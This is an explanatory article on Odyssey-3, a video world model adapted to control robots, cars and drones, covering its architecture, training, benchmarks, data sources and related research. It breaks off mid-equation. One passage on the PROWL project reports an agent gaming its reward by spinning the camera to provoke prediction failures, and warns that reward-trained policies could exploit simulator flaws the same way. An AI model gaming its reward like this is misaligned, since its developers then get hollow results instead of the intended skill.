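# Odyssey-3: one world model adapted to control robots, cars and drones

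## What Odyssey released and what a world model is

Odyssey-3 is a world model, a neural network that has learned, largely from video, to predict how a scene will change and how an action will alter it. Odyssey, an AI lab in Palo Alto, California, announced the model on 8 October 2026 and opened a research preview the same day. The company says that, with further training for each machine, the model can control robot arms and humanoid robots, drive a car, fly drones and play video games. In December, Odyssey's chief executive, Oliver Cameron, took the model to re:Invent, the yearly conference in Las Vegas run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *Keynotes* lists him as a speaker in the infrastructure session on 3 December.

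Press accounts differ on which of these dates was the launch. Popa (2026) gives the October date in *Odyssey-3 world model controls robots, cars and drones from one base*. 송 (2026), in the Korean news report *오디세이, 영상으로 학습한 월드모델 하나로 로봇팔·휴머노이드·자동차까지 움직인다*, places the unveiling on stage at re:Invent. Developers had already had the preview for eight weeks by then.

The model comes in two versions. The standard one generates video at 832 × 480 pixels and Odyssey-3 Pro at 1280 × 720, according to *Odyssey-3 генерирует физику в реальном времени* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site. The standard version balances physical accuracy against the cost of generating video, while Pro predicts physics better, according to *Odyssey-3 基础世界模型登场* (杨, 2026). In the preview, a user types a description to generate a moving scene and can then walk through it in first or third person, turn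 the camera independently, or introduce an event and watch the scene react. Developers must request API access to build on the model.

Outsiders can judge the generated video for themselves. The robots and the car are harder to judge because the accounts of them originate with Odyssey. Flexion, a humanoid robot company, has built its own control software on the model, but the results of that work in Popa's report also come from Odyssey.

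### One base, a decoder for each machine

Robots, cars and drones can share Odyssey-3's base model, a large network that Odyssey trained once on general data. Engineers then train a separate action decoder for each machine, a small network that turns the base model's internal state into that machine's control signals. An arm needs commands for its joints and gripper, while a car needs steering and acceleration, so a decoder trained for an arm can't control a car. Headlines about one model for robots, cars and drones can therefore give the false impression that an engineer could plug a single network into any of them. Darth Sahara also describes separate decoders and separate control policies on top of a common model.

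송 calls the adaptation "few-shot", meaning that each machine needs only a small number of examples showing its camera angles and how it can move. With language models, the term usually means putting a handful of examples into the prompt without changing the network, but here the examples are training data. Popa's figures are tens of hours of demonstrations for the robot arms and about 20 hours of data for driving in India. Cameron says conventional self-driving systems learn from hundreds of thousands of hours of driving data. Odyssey-3 still needs training for each machine, but Cameron hopes to get down to one example, and eventually to none, so that the model would work out unfamiliar hardware by itself.

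Because the work is divided between the base and the decoder, a robot that finishes its task shows that the two together are sufficient, but not how much of the skill came from the base. Measuring the base's contribution requires training a comparable policy on the same demonstrations, either without the base or with a different one, and comparing the two policies.

### A model of what happens next

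People use "world model" for several quite different things. Jeff Hawke, Odyssey's co-founder and chief technology officer, tried to pin the term down in a talk at the RAAIS conference in June 2026. Air Street Press' *From driving the world to dreaming it*, which reports the talk, comes from an investor in Odyssey, but the definition it records is a standard one. It belongs to model-based reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward and also learns a model of its surroundings. There a world model is a learned transition model:

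*p*(next state | past states, action)

The expression is the probability of each possible next state, given the states so far and the current action. For a model like Odyssey-3, a state is roughly what the camera shows. Past states matter because it takes at least two pictures to tell whether a ball in mid-air is rising or falling. The expression gives probabilities because a glass nudged to the edge of a table may tip or stay, so the model samples one of several possible futures. It includes the action because the same scene continues differently if the car turns left than if it brakes.

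Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Introducing Odyssey-2 Max* (Cameron, 2026) presents "next-state prediction" as the counterpart for the physical world.

Hawke credits the name "world model" to David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 paper *World Models*, though the idea of learning a model of one's environment is decades older. Ha and Schmidhuber worked with simple video games. One network compressed each frame into a short code, a second predicted the next code from the earlier ones and the player's action, and a very small controller chose the actions.

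Hawke then distinguished world models, in his sense of the term, from three related ideas. "Spatial intelligence", which the startup World Labs and others pitch, concerns the appearance and structure of a scene. Such a model might represent a whole room, including the wall behind the sofa, without being able to predict what happens when somebody pushes the sofa over. A behaviour model is the part of a self-driving car or robot that chooses actions. In the notation above it is *p*(action | past states), so the action is the output rather than an input. Some researchers also argue that large language models already contain a "proxy" world model, an implicit understanding of how things work learned from text. Even if they are right, nobody trained those language models to predict the next scene from a scene and an action.

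The definition suits Odyssey, since it excludes several competitors. It also qualifies Odyssey's own claims. In Hawke's terms, a behaviour model built on a world model steers a car in India, and "a world model drives a car" is shorthand for that combination.

### The basic terms, with a kettle

Anyone who can fill a mug from a kettle has some sort of world model. They know that tilting the kettle further makes the water come faster, and that pouring too long makes the mug overflow. Their *policy* is the rule that turns what they see and feel into the next small movement of the wrist. In a robot, the policy is a neural network that turns sensor readings into control signals.

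The *embodiment* is the particular body doing the pouring, with its own reach, grip and viewpoint. If a robot with a two-fingered gripper and a camera on its forearm takes over the kettle, all the control signals change, but the water behaves the same way. This gives reason to hope that one base model could serve many bodies.

A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing the task with the machine, for instance by steering a robot arm remotely. It includes the control signals as well as the pictures. A cookery video is not a demonstration, because it shows a hand and a kettle but does not record the commands that would make a given robot do the same. Ordinary video is abundant, whereas every hour of demonstration requires somebody to operate a robot for an hour. Odyssey tries to learn as much as possible from video and uses demonstrations only for the rest.

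A *rollout* is a sequence of predictions in which each one is the starting point for the next. Someone picturing the pour before it begins imagines the water level half a second from now, then uses that level to imagine the next half second. Mistakes carry over from one step to the next. If each step had a 99 per cent chance of being right, and one wrong step spoiled the rest, a rollout of a hundred steps would be right only about 37 per cent of the time. Hawke says this build-up of error is why a continuous stream of generated video is much harder to produce than a fixed-length clip.

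The last distinction is between open-loop and closed-loop tests. In an *open-loop* test, engineers play back a recording of a good pour and compare the tilt the policy chooses at each moment with the tilt the human chose. A bad choice lowers the score but doesn't affect the next frame, which still shows the water level from the human's pour. In a *closed-loop* test, the policy's actions determine what it sees next. If it tilts the kettle too early, the mug is soon fuller than in any demonstration, and the policy has to recover from its own mistake. Policies that score well in open-loop tests can fail in closed-loop ones, so closed-loop results are more informative. A world model allows closed-loop testing without a real kettle by predicting what the camera would see after each action.

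### Two uses for the same model

Both ways Odyssey uses the model have precedents in Ha and Schmidhuber's paper. In a car-racing game, their controller used the world model's internal codes as input. In a version of the shooting game *Doom*, they trained the controller entirely inside the game the model generated, then moved it to the real game.

The first use builds a policy on the world model. To predict video well, a network must represent in its internal state where objects are and how they are moving. The action decoder reads that state instead of learning everything from raw pixels. The robot arms work this way. The real camera supplies a new image at every step, so a small prediction error has little time to affect the robot's actions.

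In the second use, the world model is a simulator, and the policy practises in the scenes it generates. Darth Sahara reports that Odyssey presents the model chiefly in this role. The attraction is lower cost and greater safety. The Next Web's *Odyssey took Nvidia’s money* (2026) gives the example of a robotics company that could run thousands of training scenarios in simulation and keep its factory floor free. In an interview that 송 summarises, Cameron suggested that world models could also become the ideal training environment for language models.

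Errors do more harm in a simulator because there is no real camera input to correct them during training. If a generated mug never overflows, the policy learns to keep pouring. Hawke said at RAAIS that an agent trained in a learned environment will not be better than that environment.

In Odyssey's PROWL project, researchers put an agent into a learned version of the game *Minecraft*, rewarded it for finding places where the world model's predictions failed, and used those failures as new training material. The agent at first stood still and spun the camera very fast to cause failures, so the team added a penalty for straying too far from the behaviour of an agent that actually plays the game. Air Street Press reports a clear improvement in the base model but gives no figure. The agent readily found weak spots in the learned simulator, and a policy trained by reward in such a simulator could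 do the same.

### The company behind it

Cameron and Hawke, who had both worked on self-driving cars, started Odyssey in late 2023. Cameron had founded Voyage, a startup that the robotaxi company Cruise acquired, according to Masters of Scale's *What comes after large language models (Odyssey's Oliver Cameron)*. He later became a vice president for product at Cruise. Hawke was a founding engineer at Wayve, which trains a single network end to end to drive cars. In June 2026 Odyssey had about 55 staff in Palo Alto, London and Zurich.

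That background explains much of the design. Cameron now argues that the industry built self-driving cars the wrong way, with separate models for perceiving, predicting and planning, and with hand-written rules that tie the whole system to a narrow domain. Hawke concluded from the same years that systems trained end to end from data almost always win, and that general models overtake specialised ones. His example for the second point was legal software, where he could not name a specialised model that had kept its lead over general ones such as Anthropic's Claude. The example is fair, but language tasks all share one medium, while drones and robot arms have different controls.

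Odyssey's earlier models generated worlds for people or software agents to act in:

- Odyssey-1, a playable research preview, came out on 28 May 2025, with Cameron (2025), in *Introducing Odyssey-1*, already promising "an entirely new form of intelligence".
- Odyssey-2 followed on 27 October 2025. Users type and the video responds at once, much as in a conversation with a language model, in the comparison that Cameron (2025), in *Introducing Odyssey-2*, draws.
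- On 23 January 2026 the company released Odyssey-2 Pro together with an interface for developers. Cameron (2026), in *The GPT-2 Moment for World Models Is Here*, likened the step to the early days of OpenAI's language models, when developers began to experiment with them.
- Odyssey-2 Max, a larger model aimed at physical accuracy, appeared on 21 April 2026.
- Starchild-1, in May 2026, generated sound and pictures in one stream. Agora-1 let several participants share one generated world, and Hawke had his RAAIS audience play a generated version of the game *GoldenEye* on their phones.

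Odyssey funded the next step with a $310 million round, announced on 17 June 2026, that valued the company at $1.45 billion. It had raised only about $27 million before. The investment firm Natural Capital led the round, and the other investors included Amazon, AMD Ventures, Google's venture arm GV, EQT and In-Q-Tel, a fund with links to the CIA. AWS became Odyssey's preferred cloud provider and supplies it with Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Amazon was therefore both an investor in Odyssey and a supplier to it when it hosted re:Invent in December.

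Accounts of the round conflict on whether the chipmaker Nvidia invested. The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026) lists Amazon as an investor alongside the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD. Cameron (2026), in *Our $325M Fundraise to Accelerate World Simulation*, also lists Nvidia, but that post is dated 8 June, nine days before the announcement, and gives a different total, so it is probably an early draft. Odyssey's press release does not mention Nvidia, and neither do the reports by Kalita for Reuters and by Dotson (2026), in *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*, or the notice from AMD's lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2026). The most likely source of the confusion is that Nvidia's venture arm had backed Odyssey's previous round four months earlier, as The Next Web reports. Nvidia may still have taken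 a small stake in the June round, since the official list of investors ends with "and others".

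## How the base model learns to predict video

Odyssey-3's base model is an autoregressive diffusion transformer, according to 杨. "Autoregressive" means that the model generates video one step at a time and uses each result as input for the next. "Diffusion" means that it makes each step by starting from random noise and removing the noise over several passes. A transformer is a type of neural network also used in language models.

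The fullest technical account is Cameron's April 2026 description of the previous model, Odyssey-2 Max. It is the source for the latents, flow matching, key-value cache, few-step denoising and training stages discussed below. Odyssey-3 has the same broad architecture, so it probably keeps most of these parts. Odyssey trained Odyssey-2 Max on several hundred Nvidia B200 chips, but 송 reports that it used Amazon's Trainium 3 for Odyssey-3.

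### One step of prediction

Suppose the model has generated a few seconds of a kitchen scene, and the user now turns the camera left. The next piece of video takes five operations:

1. The model holds the earlier video as latents, which are compressed arrays of numbers. An encoder network makes latents from real footage, while generated video is already in that form.
2. The model fills a new, empty latent with random noise.
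3. The transformer takes in the noisy latent, the past latents and the camera command, and estimates how the noisy latent should change.
4. The model makes part of that change and repeats the estimate until the noise is gone.
5. An image decoder turns the finished latent into pixels for the screen. (This is a different network from the action decoder that controls a machine.) The model also adds the latent to its record of the past, ready for the next step.

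Compression makes this computationally feasible. A standard Odyssey-3 frame is 832 × 480 pixels and contains about 1.2 million colour values. If an encoder shrank each side by a factor of eight, a common choice in video models, the transformer would process 6,240 positions (104 × 60), each with a short list of numbers, instead of nearly 400,000 pixels.

Odyssey-2 Max's latents are continuous, meaning their numbers can take any value. Some other video models use discrete tokens, as language models do, and must round each patch of the picture to the nearest entry in a fixed vocabulary. Rounding loses detail, such as the exact position of an edge, and Cameron says continuous latents avoid this limit on quality.

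Actions also enter the transformer as lists of numbers, called embeddings. A small network converts each key press, typed sentence or joint command into an embedding, which lets the transformer handle them all in the same way. Odyssey-2 Max takes a new action input for every latent it generates, so a command can take effect at the next step.

### The flow-matching objective

During training, the transformer learns to make the estimate in the third operation. Cameron says the method is flow matching but gives no formula, so what follows is the standard version, and Odyssey's may differ in its details.

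Take a real video and pick one latent from it, *x*. Draw a latent of the same size filled with random noise, *ε*. Then pick a number *t* between 0 and 1 and mix the two:

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*) *ε* + *t* *x*

At *t* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *t* = 1 it is the real latent. As *t* rises, the mixture moves in a straight line from one to the other, at a constant velocity of *x* − *ε*. The network's job is to estimate that velocity from the mixture alone, with the past and the action as clues. The training objective measures how far off it is:

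*L*(*θ*) = E ‖ *v*(*x*ₜ, *t*, *h*, *a*; *θ*) − (*x* − *ε*) ‖²

Here *v* is the network's estimate of the velocity, and *θ* stands for the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters. The history *h* is the set of past latents, and *a* is the action. Inside the double bars, the true velocity is subtracted from the estimate. The bars with the square mean squaring each number in that difference and adding up the results. E is the average over many videos, noise samples and values of *t*. Training adjusts *θ* to make *L* as small as possible.

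For example, if a latent is a single number with a real value of 0.8 and the noise is −0.4, the true velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. At *t* = 0.25, the mixture is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1. If the network correctly estimates the velocity as 1.2, adding the remaining three quarters of it to the mixture recovers the real value, −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8.

When the model generates video, it has no real latent to aim for, so it follows the direction the network estimates. It starts from noise at *t* = 0, takes a small step in that direction, estimates the direction again from the new position, and repeats until *t* = 1. Different starting noise leads to different results, which is how the model samples one of several possible futures.

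The model can't go from noise to a finished picture in one big step because it is trained to minimize squared error. When several outcomes are possible, the estimate with the lowest average squared error is their average. If a glass at the edge of a table might tip or might stay, the first estimate, made from pure noise, is a blend of both, with a faint, half-fallen glass. After a few small steps, the mixture of noise and picture leans towards one outcome, the estimates follow it, and the final picture shows a glass that has either fallen or not.

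### Why the model uses only the past

Most video generators produce a whole clip at once. These models are *bidirectional*, meaning every frame can draw on later frames as well as earlier ones. They do this through attention, the mechanism that lets each part of a transformer's input draw information from other parts.

Suppose such a model generates five seconds of driving in which the car turns left at the fourth second. Two seconds in, the car may already be moving into the left-hand lane, because the model worked out both moments together. This doesn't work when a person is steering, because the model needs the whole clip to finish the early frames and the driver hasn't yet decided where to turn. If the driver then goes right, the frames already on the screen show the car preparing to turn left. Cameron uses this argument to exclude the video generators Sora, Veo, Kling and Runway from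 his definition of a world model.

A *causal* model blocks attention to later frames. It splits the probability of a video into a chain:

*p*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ | actions) = *p*(*x*₁ | *a*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁, *a*₁, *a*₂) × *p*(*x*₃ | *x*₁, *x*₂, *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃)

Each factor includes only the frames and actions up to its time step. Changing the action *a*₃ therefore affects the third frame and every later one, but not the first two.

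Engineers could make a bidirectional model partly interactive by chaining short clips, but an action would have no effect until the next clip began. When Odyssey-2 came out in October 2025, Cameron wrote that most bidirectional models took one to two minutes to produce five seconds of footage, which is 12 to 24 times slower than real time. Odyssey-2 produced a frame every 50 milliseconds, or 20 per second.

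Odyssey-2 nevertheless began training as a bidirectional model, and the team converted it to causal generation over several stages. Odyssey did the same with Starchild-1, its model for sound and pictures, according to Air Street Press' *Odyssey raises $310M Series B for world models*. Cameron doesn't say whether Odyssey-2 Max started this way.

Converting the model from bidirectional to causal removes its access to future frames. A bidirectional generator can place a thrown ball correctly in mid-air because it also works out where the ball lands, whereas a causal one must settle each position before generating the next. Cameron regards this as an advantage, because a model that can't use the future will go wrong unless it has learned how motion, light and contact develop. For example, he says a model can infer the slope, curvature and speed of ocean waves from previous frames, then predict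 that the crest will advance and the foam will drift. This is a good reason to expect causal training to reward some knowledge of physics, but it doesn't guarantee much of it. Waves can look convincing while travelling at the wrong speed, and a model trained on appearances has only a weak incentive to correct an error that is barely visible.

### Remembering cheaply and generating quickly

A causal model can reuse its earlier work. In attention, the network computes a *key*, which is a kind of label, and a *value*, which is the content it labels, for each position in the video. When the model generates a new frame, it compares the frame's *queries* with all the stored keys and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. Past frames never depend on later ones, so their keys and values stay the same once computed. The model can therefore store them in a key-value cache and process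 only the new frame.

A cache saves much of the computation in a long rollout. Two minutes of video at 20 frames per second is 2,400 frames. Without a cache, the model would have to process one frame, then two, then three, and so on up to 2,400, or about 2.9 million frames in all. With a cache, it processes each frame once for storage and then reads back the stored result.

The cache keeps growing, however, and comparing each new frame with everything in it gets slower. Odyssey-2 Max combines local and global context, which presumably means close attention to recent frames and a coarser view of older ones. Cameron also credits the company's own cache design with allowing training on sequences up to 20 times longer than in earlier work, though he doesn't say which work. Training on these sequences uses full backpropagation, so an error in a late frame can be used to correct how the network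 handled a much earlier one.

Long sequences matter because some events can be predicted only from things that happened much earlier. *The Dawn of a World Simulator* (Cameron, 2025) gives the example of someone who starts running a bath, leaves the room for several minutes and comes back. To show the right water level, the model has to keep track of the tub while it is out of view. Engineers could build in a separate memory, or they could train on sequences long enough that the model can't predict well without remembering. Odyssey-2 Max's longer sequences are a step toward the second approach, although a five-minute absence is 6,000 frames at 20 frames per second.

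Speed also depends on the number of denoising steps. Suppose one pass through the transformer takes 10 milliseconds. Forty passes would take 400 milliseconds, eight times too long for a frame every 50 milliseconds, while four would fit. Few-step distillation can cut the number from forty to four without producing the half-fallen glass. Engineers first train a *teacher* network that takes many small steps, then train a *student* to reach the teacher's result in a few large ones.

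The student can succeed where a direct jump fails because the teacher's small steps always lead from a given past, action and sample of noise to the same picture. In one common form of distillation, the student learns to match that picture rather than an average of several possible futures. Cameron says that Odyssey-2 Max generates high-quality video in a few steps after distillation, but gives neither the number of steps nor a comparison with the undistilled model. Distilled models can lose detail or variety, and losing variety would matter in a simulator because rare outcomes are often the ones a robot most needs to practise.

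### Three stages of training

Cameron divides the training of Odyssey-2 Max into three stages. In the first, which covers general visual dynamics, the model learns from a large body of video how scenes tend to change. This stage doesn't need a record of actions, so it can use ordinary footage.

The next stage, interaction and task conditioning, teaches the model to respond to actions and other signals. Video alone is a poor guide to the effects of actions, because footage from a car may look much the same whether the car slowed because the driver braked or because the road went uphill. If the recording also includes the driver's pedal inputs, the model can separate what the action caused from what would have happened anyway. Cameron mentions "interaction data" as a source for Odyssey's models but doesn't say how much there is or how many kinds of action it covers.

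The final stage aims at long-horizon stability, which means training the model to keep generating over an extended rollout.

### How errors build up, and how training limits them

If each step makes the existing error 2 per cent larger, after 120 steps it will have grown by a factor of 1.02¹²⁰, or about 11. With one frame per step at 20 frames per second, this takes six seconds. An object that was one pixel out of place is then about 11 pixels out, and everything it touches has also moved.

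Odyssey says its Odyssey-2 models can generate video for 120 seconds or more. If the error grew by 2 per cent a step, it would multiply by more than a hundred billion billion over the 2,400 frames in 120 seconds, and the picture would become unusable long before the end. For the error to grow only 11-fold over the full two minutes, it would have to grow by about 0.1 per cent a step.

Errors grow partly because the network always receives real past frames in ordinary training, but in a rollout it receives frames it generated itself, which contain faint flaws it has never seen before. If the rim of a mug comes out slightly blurred, the network may treat the blur as a property of the mug and reproduce it in later frames, perhaps a little more strongly.

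Long-rollout training removes the mismatch by letting the model generate a stretch of video during training, with its own output as the past. When the later frames go wrong, training adjusts the parameters, so the model learns to pull a slightly damaged scene back towards a plausible one. A simple equation shows why this helps:

*e*ₖ₊₁ = *g* *e*ₖ + *d*

Here *e*ₖ is the error after step *k*, *g* is the factor by which each step multiplies the existing error, and *d* is the new error each step adds. If *g* is 1.02, the error grows without limit. If training brings *g* down to 0.9, so that each step corrects a tenth of the existing error, the total levels off at ten times *d*, however long the rollout lasts.

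Errors in generated video are hard to define because a recording shows only one possible future. A generated video in which a glass stays on the table may be just as realistic as the recording in which it falls. Researchers therefore often use a second network to score whether generated video looks real, instead of comparing it with the recording frame by frame. Another method, which takes less computation, is to add noise to the real past frames during training so that the model learns to predict from imperfect input. Cameron describes the purpose of Odyssey's final stage but not its method.

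Models that generate more than video can fail in additional ways. In Starchild-1, sound and video run on different clocks, and Air Street Press notes that a small error in one can corrupt the other during a long rollout.

A stable rollout can still be inaccurate. For example, a model could keep its errors small by letting every scene gradually stop moving, but those rollouts would be useless for training a robot.

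### What happened when Odyssey scaled up

Odyssey-2 Max has three times as many parameters as Odyssey-2 Pro, and Odyssey used ten times as much computing power to train it. Its physics score on VBench 2, a benchmark for the faithfulness of generated video, rose from 49.67 to 58.52. The score covers mechanics, heat, materials and whether objects look consistent from different viewpoints. On PAI-Bench, a benchmark for physical AI, the physics score rose from 91.67 to 93.02.

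Cameron published these scores alongside scores for Nvidia's Cosmos models. Some of the figures come from earlier papers, and Odyssey measured the rest itself. "2B" and "14B" in the Cosmos names stand for 2 and 14 billion parameters.

| Model | VBench 2 physics | PAI-Bench physics |
|---|---|---|
| Odyssey-2 | 48.58 | 89.50 |
| Odyssey-2 Pro | 49.67 | 91.67 |
| Odyssey-2 Max | 58.52 | 93.02 |
| Cosmos-Predict2-14B | 39.22 | 89.20 |
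| Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B | 35.61 | 91.70 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5-14B | 44.92 | 93.50 |

Cameron concludes that physics improves with scale. The gain of almost nine points is large compared with the one point between Odyssey-2 and Odyssey-2 Pro, and it's reasonable to think scale contributed. But size, data and training all increased together. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data processed, so with three times the parameters and ten times the compute, the larger model probably processed a little over three times as much data. Comparing these two models can't show how much of the gain came from each factor, or from changes in design.

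In the Cosmos rows, Predict2.5-14B scores 9.3 points higher on VBench 2 than the Predict2.5 model with one-seventh as many parameters, which supports Cameron's view. But it also scores 5.7 points higher than Predict2-14B, an older model of the same size. Better data or training can evidently raise the score by more than half of Odyssey's gain without adding parameters.

Language-model researchers found scaling laws by training many models of different sizes in the same way and plotting their prediction error. A similar series of world models would show whether their improvement follows a regular curve. Two models are too few to show this or to predict another nine-point gain from the next tenfold increase in compute. Popa's launch report gives Odyssey-3's score on a different test, Physics-IQ Verified, so it can't be used as a third data point.

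In the same comparison, Cameron's figures show slight falls from Pro to Max in motion smoothness and in the consistency of subjects and backgrounds, although he writes that these improved similarly. Background consistency, for instance, dropped from 95.84 to 94.08. The falls could simply mean that more happens in the newer model's videos, since a still scene is easy to keep consistent. Image quality rose from 67.46 to 71.17.

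Nvidia's larger Predict2.5 model also appears to beat Odyssey-2 Max on PAI-Bench physics, by 93.50 to 93.02, but the Nvidia score may be a mistake. In the same row, the Nvidia model has 70.00 for motion smoothness, while every other model has at least 98. The numbers would look normal if they were moved one column to the right.

### How large Odyssey-3 is

Odyssey-3 has 14 billion parameters, 송 reports. Cameron called this large for a world model but small next to the most advanced language models, which have trillions. Odyssey's founders estimate that world models are about a hundredth the size of language models. That is consistent with these figures, since a hundred times 14 billion is 1.4 trillion. Cameron gives the size of Odyssey-2 Max only as a multiple of Odyssey-2 Pro, so it's unclear how much larger Odyssey-3 is than its predecessor.

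The founders' comparison suggests that world models have plenty of room to grow. But a real-time world model has to finish every frame on schedule, whereas a chatbot can take several seconds to answer. At two bytes per parameter, 14 billion parameters take up 28 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of them on each pass. With four passes per frame and 20 frames per second, it has to read 2,240 gigabytes every second. A model a hundred times larger would need a hundred times as much, unless it used only some of its parameters at a time or generated several frames together.

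Odyssey made estimates of this kind before it trained Odyssey-2 Max. Its engineers used *roofline* calculations to make sure the finished model would run in real time. These calculations give the highest speed a chip could reach with a particular network. In his recent interview, Cameron described a cycle in which the company builds a capable model, makes it cheaper to run, and uses the savings to train a larger one. The larger model trains the next generation of small models. He expects Odyssey's models to grow considerably.

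### Where the training video comes from

Odyssey combines video from the internet, licensed footage of people at work, and physics simulation, according to 송's report on an interview in which Cameron discussed the training data. Nilay Patel conducted the interview for *Decoder*, a podcast from the technology site The Verge. *機器人會自己插電 美新創估1年內進家庭* (羅, 2026) dates the interview's publication to 5 December. 송 doesn't give the proportions of the three sources, which matter a good deal for judging the model.

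Internet video offers the widest range of scenes, from surf to traffic. But it rarely records the actions of the person filming or driving, and much of it is edited into short shots that are little help in learning what happens over ten minutes. The work footage is closer to what a robot needs. Data companies have workers wear cameras to record their tasks in the first person, so hands and tools fill the frame much as they would for a humanoid robot with a camera in its head. But like any ordinary video, this footage lacks control signals.

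Physics simulation can supply exact actions and their results, and it can produce accidents that nobody would want to film. But a simulator contains only the physics that its programmers put in. Cameron made this point in December 2025, when he contrasted world models with hand-built simulators and said that an engine for rigid objects is no use for weather. If Odyssey-3 learned partly from simulators, its knowledge of physics doesn't come from observation alone, and it may have picked up their simplifications.

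Copyright is the main legal question about the internet video. Cameron said that early models learned from video scraped from the web, a practice that is now the subject of lawsuits. He said that new data companies, most of which have appeared in the past year or so, are meeting the need for data, and that suppliers have to follow copyright rules. Licensed footage reduces the legal risk only for the part of the data it covers. Odyssey still uses internet video, and 송 doesn't report whether the company has licences for it.

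The licensed footage includes recordings from cameras worn by workers, a practice Cameron conceded sounds "dystopian". These workers are demonstrating skills that robots may later use in their place. A licence between Odyssey and a data company doesn't by itself settle whether the workers could refuse to wear the camera or whether they receive any of the fee.

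## How the model's predictions become a machine's controls

Odyssey-3's base model produces video, but a robot arm needs an angle for each joint. The action decoder produces such commands, mainly from the base model's internal features, which are the lists of numbers passed between the transformer's layers as it makes a prediction. Decoders usually also take in the machine's own readings, such as joint angles or speed, because a camera shows these only roughly.

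The output for a robot arm is typically a target position for each joint and an opening width for the gripper. A drone needs speeds and turning rates, and a video game needs button presses and mouse movements. *Cosmos 3* (2026), Nvidia's report on its world models, notes that controls also differ in their units and rates. Odyssey hasn't published the size of its decoders or the exact commands they produce.

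### Learning from recorded controls

Engineers train a decoder to imitate people. Each training example pairs the features and readings at one moment with the control that the human operator used at that moment. The simplest objective is:

*L*(*φ*) = E ‖ *D*(*f*ₜ, *q*ₜ; *φ*) − *a*ₜ ‖²

*D* is the decoder and *φ* is its parameters. At time *t*, *f*ₜ is the base model's features, *q*ₜ is the machine's readings, and *a*ₜ is the recorded control. E is the average over the demonstrations. If the driver steered 4 degrees and the decoder's output is 3, the squared error is 1. Training adjusts *φ* to minimise the average squared error. For game buttons, which are either pressed or not, engineers usually penalise the decoder for giving a low probability to the button the player pressed.

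Squared error causes the same problem with actions as with pictures. Suppose a lorry is parked in the road, and half the drivers steer 10 degrees left around it and half steer 10 degrees right. The output with the lowest average squared error is zero degrees, which takes the car straight into the lorry.

Many recent decoders avoid this by using flow matching for actions as well as video. Such a decoder starts from a random sequence of actions and refines it in several steps, as the base model does with a noisy latent. Depending on the starting noise, the car steers left or right around the lorry, and rarely straight at it. Odyssey doesn't say which training objective its decoder uses.

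Both objectives measure agreement with a recording, so a low error is only an open-loop result.

### Whether the base changes for each machine

Odyssey hasn't disclosed whether it freezes the base model while training a decoder. If it freezes the base, the same copy can be used for a robot arm and a car, and training for one machine can't damage what the base learned from video. If it adjusts the base each time, each machine has its own version, and "one model" means that the versions share a starting point.

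Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a compromise in which engineers freeze each large table of parameters *W* and train a small correction *BA*, so that the network uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072, less than 1 per cent as many. *SpatialVAM* (2026) reports a test on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, in which adjusting every parameter gave 87.4 per cent success. LoRA did about as well and needed much less computing power and memory.

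Odyssey has a reason to adjust the base model at least slightly, because a camera on a robot's wrist gives a view that is rare in ordinary video. The examples for each new machine are included partly to cover that machine's camera angles.

### Three designs in open research

Other laboratories have published more about how they connect video models to controls. *TAPESTRY* (2026) sorts their work into three designs.

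One design computes the robot's actions from the video model's internal features. *mimic-video* (Pai, Achenbach and colleagues, 2025) uses an open Nvidia video model with 2 billion parameters. Given five frames and a written instruction, the model starts generating future frames from noise. The system stops this process early, and a small decoder turns features from an intermediate layer into a sequence of robot actions. A single pass through the video model usually works well, even though the picture at that stage would still be mostly noise. A rough forecast is evidently enough for the next few movements, so the robot doesn't have to wait for finished video.

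Pai and colleagues first adjusted the video model with LoRA on robot video, without recorded actions. Then they froze that model and trained only the decoder.

Another design generates the future frames first and then works out which action would lead from one to the next. The second part is called an inverse dynamics model:

*p*(action | current frame, next frame)

If the gripper is 2 millimetres further left in the next frame, the inverse model finds the joint commands that would move it there. This separates deciding what should happen from working out how to make it happen. An inverse model for one arm could in principle serve every task that arm performs, and engineers could replace the video model without retraining the inverse model. *StableIDM* (2026) describes this modularity as an advantage over designs that train the two parts together.

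Generated video may show a movement the robot can't make, such as an arm that stretches by a few centimetres. *EVA* (2026) uses the inverse model to improve the video model by rewarding videos whose inferred actions are smooth and stay within the robot's speed and acceleration limits.

The remaining design trains one network to generate both video and actions. Probability theory allows several orders, for instance:

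*p*(video, actions | past) = *p*(video | past) × *p*(actions | video, past)

The network can also generate the actions first and then predict the video, or generate both together. Some models of this kind train on video but don't generate it when in use. *HWAM* (2026) gives the example of Fast-WAM, which predicts actions directly from the current observation.

Odyssey's account is closest to *mimic-video*, which also describes a small network that reads the internal state of a large video model. The similarity may be limited, since Odyssey doesn't say which layers the decoder reads or whether the base model starts to predict the future before the decoder acts.

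### DriveWAM

*DriveWAM* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts Wan2.2, an open, general video model with 5 billion parameters, for driving. The researchers are from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and the ride-hailing company Didi. Their system combines the last two designs by using one transformer to generate both video and actions, but predicting the video first and then inferring the actions from it.

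DriveWAM works in chunks of four seconds:

1. The transformer receives past video and actions, along with the car's speed, acceleration and path curvature.
2. A separate, frozen vision-language model writes two sentences about the road ahead, for example that the car should yield to a pedestrian.
3. The transformer predicts the latents for the next four seconds of video, at one frame per second. It takes three denoising steps and stops 40 per cent of the way from noise to a finished picture.
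4. The same transformer generates 40 actions, ten for each second, using the predicted video as a guide. A small decoder network converts its output into changes in the car's position and heading.
5. When the next real camera images arrive, the system adds them to its history and repeats the process.

The output is a path, so a real car would need another controller to turn it into steering and pedal commands. The training objective adds the errors for video and actions:

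*L* = E [ ‖ *v̂*ᶻ − *v*ᶻ ‖² + *β* ‖ *v̂*ᵃ − *v*ᵃ ‖² ]

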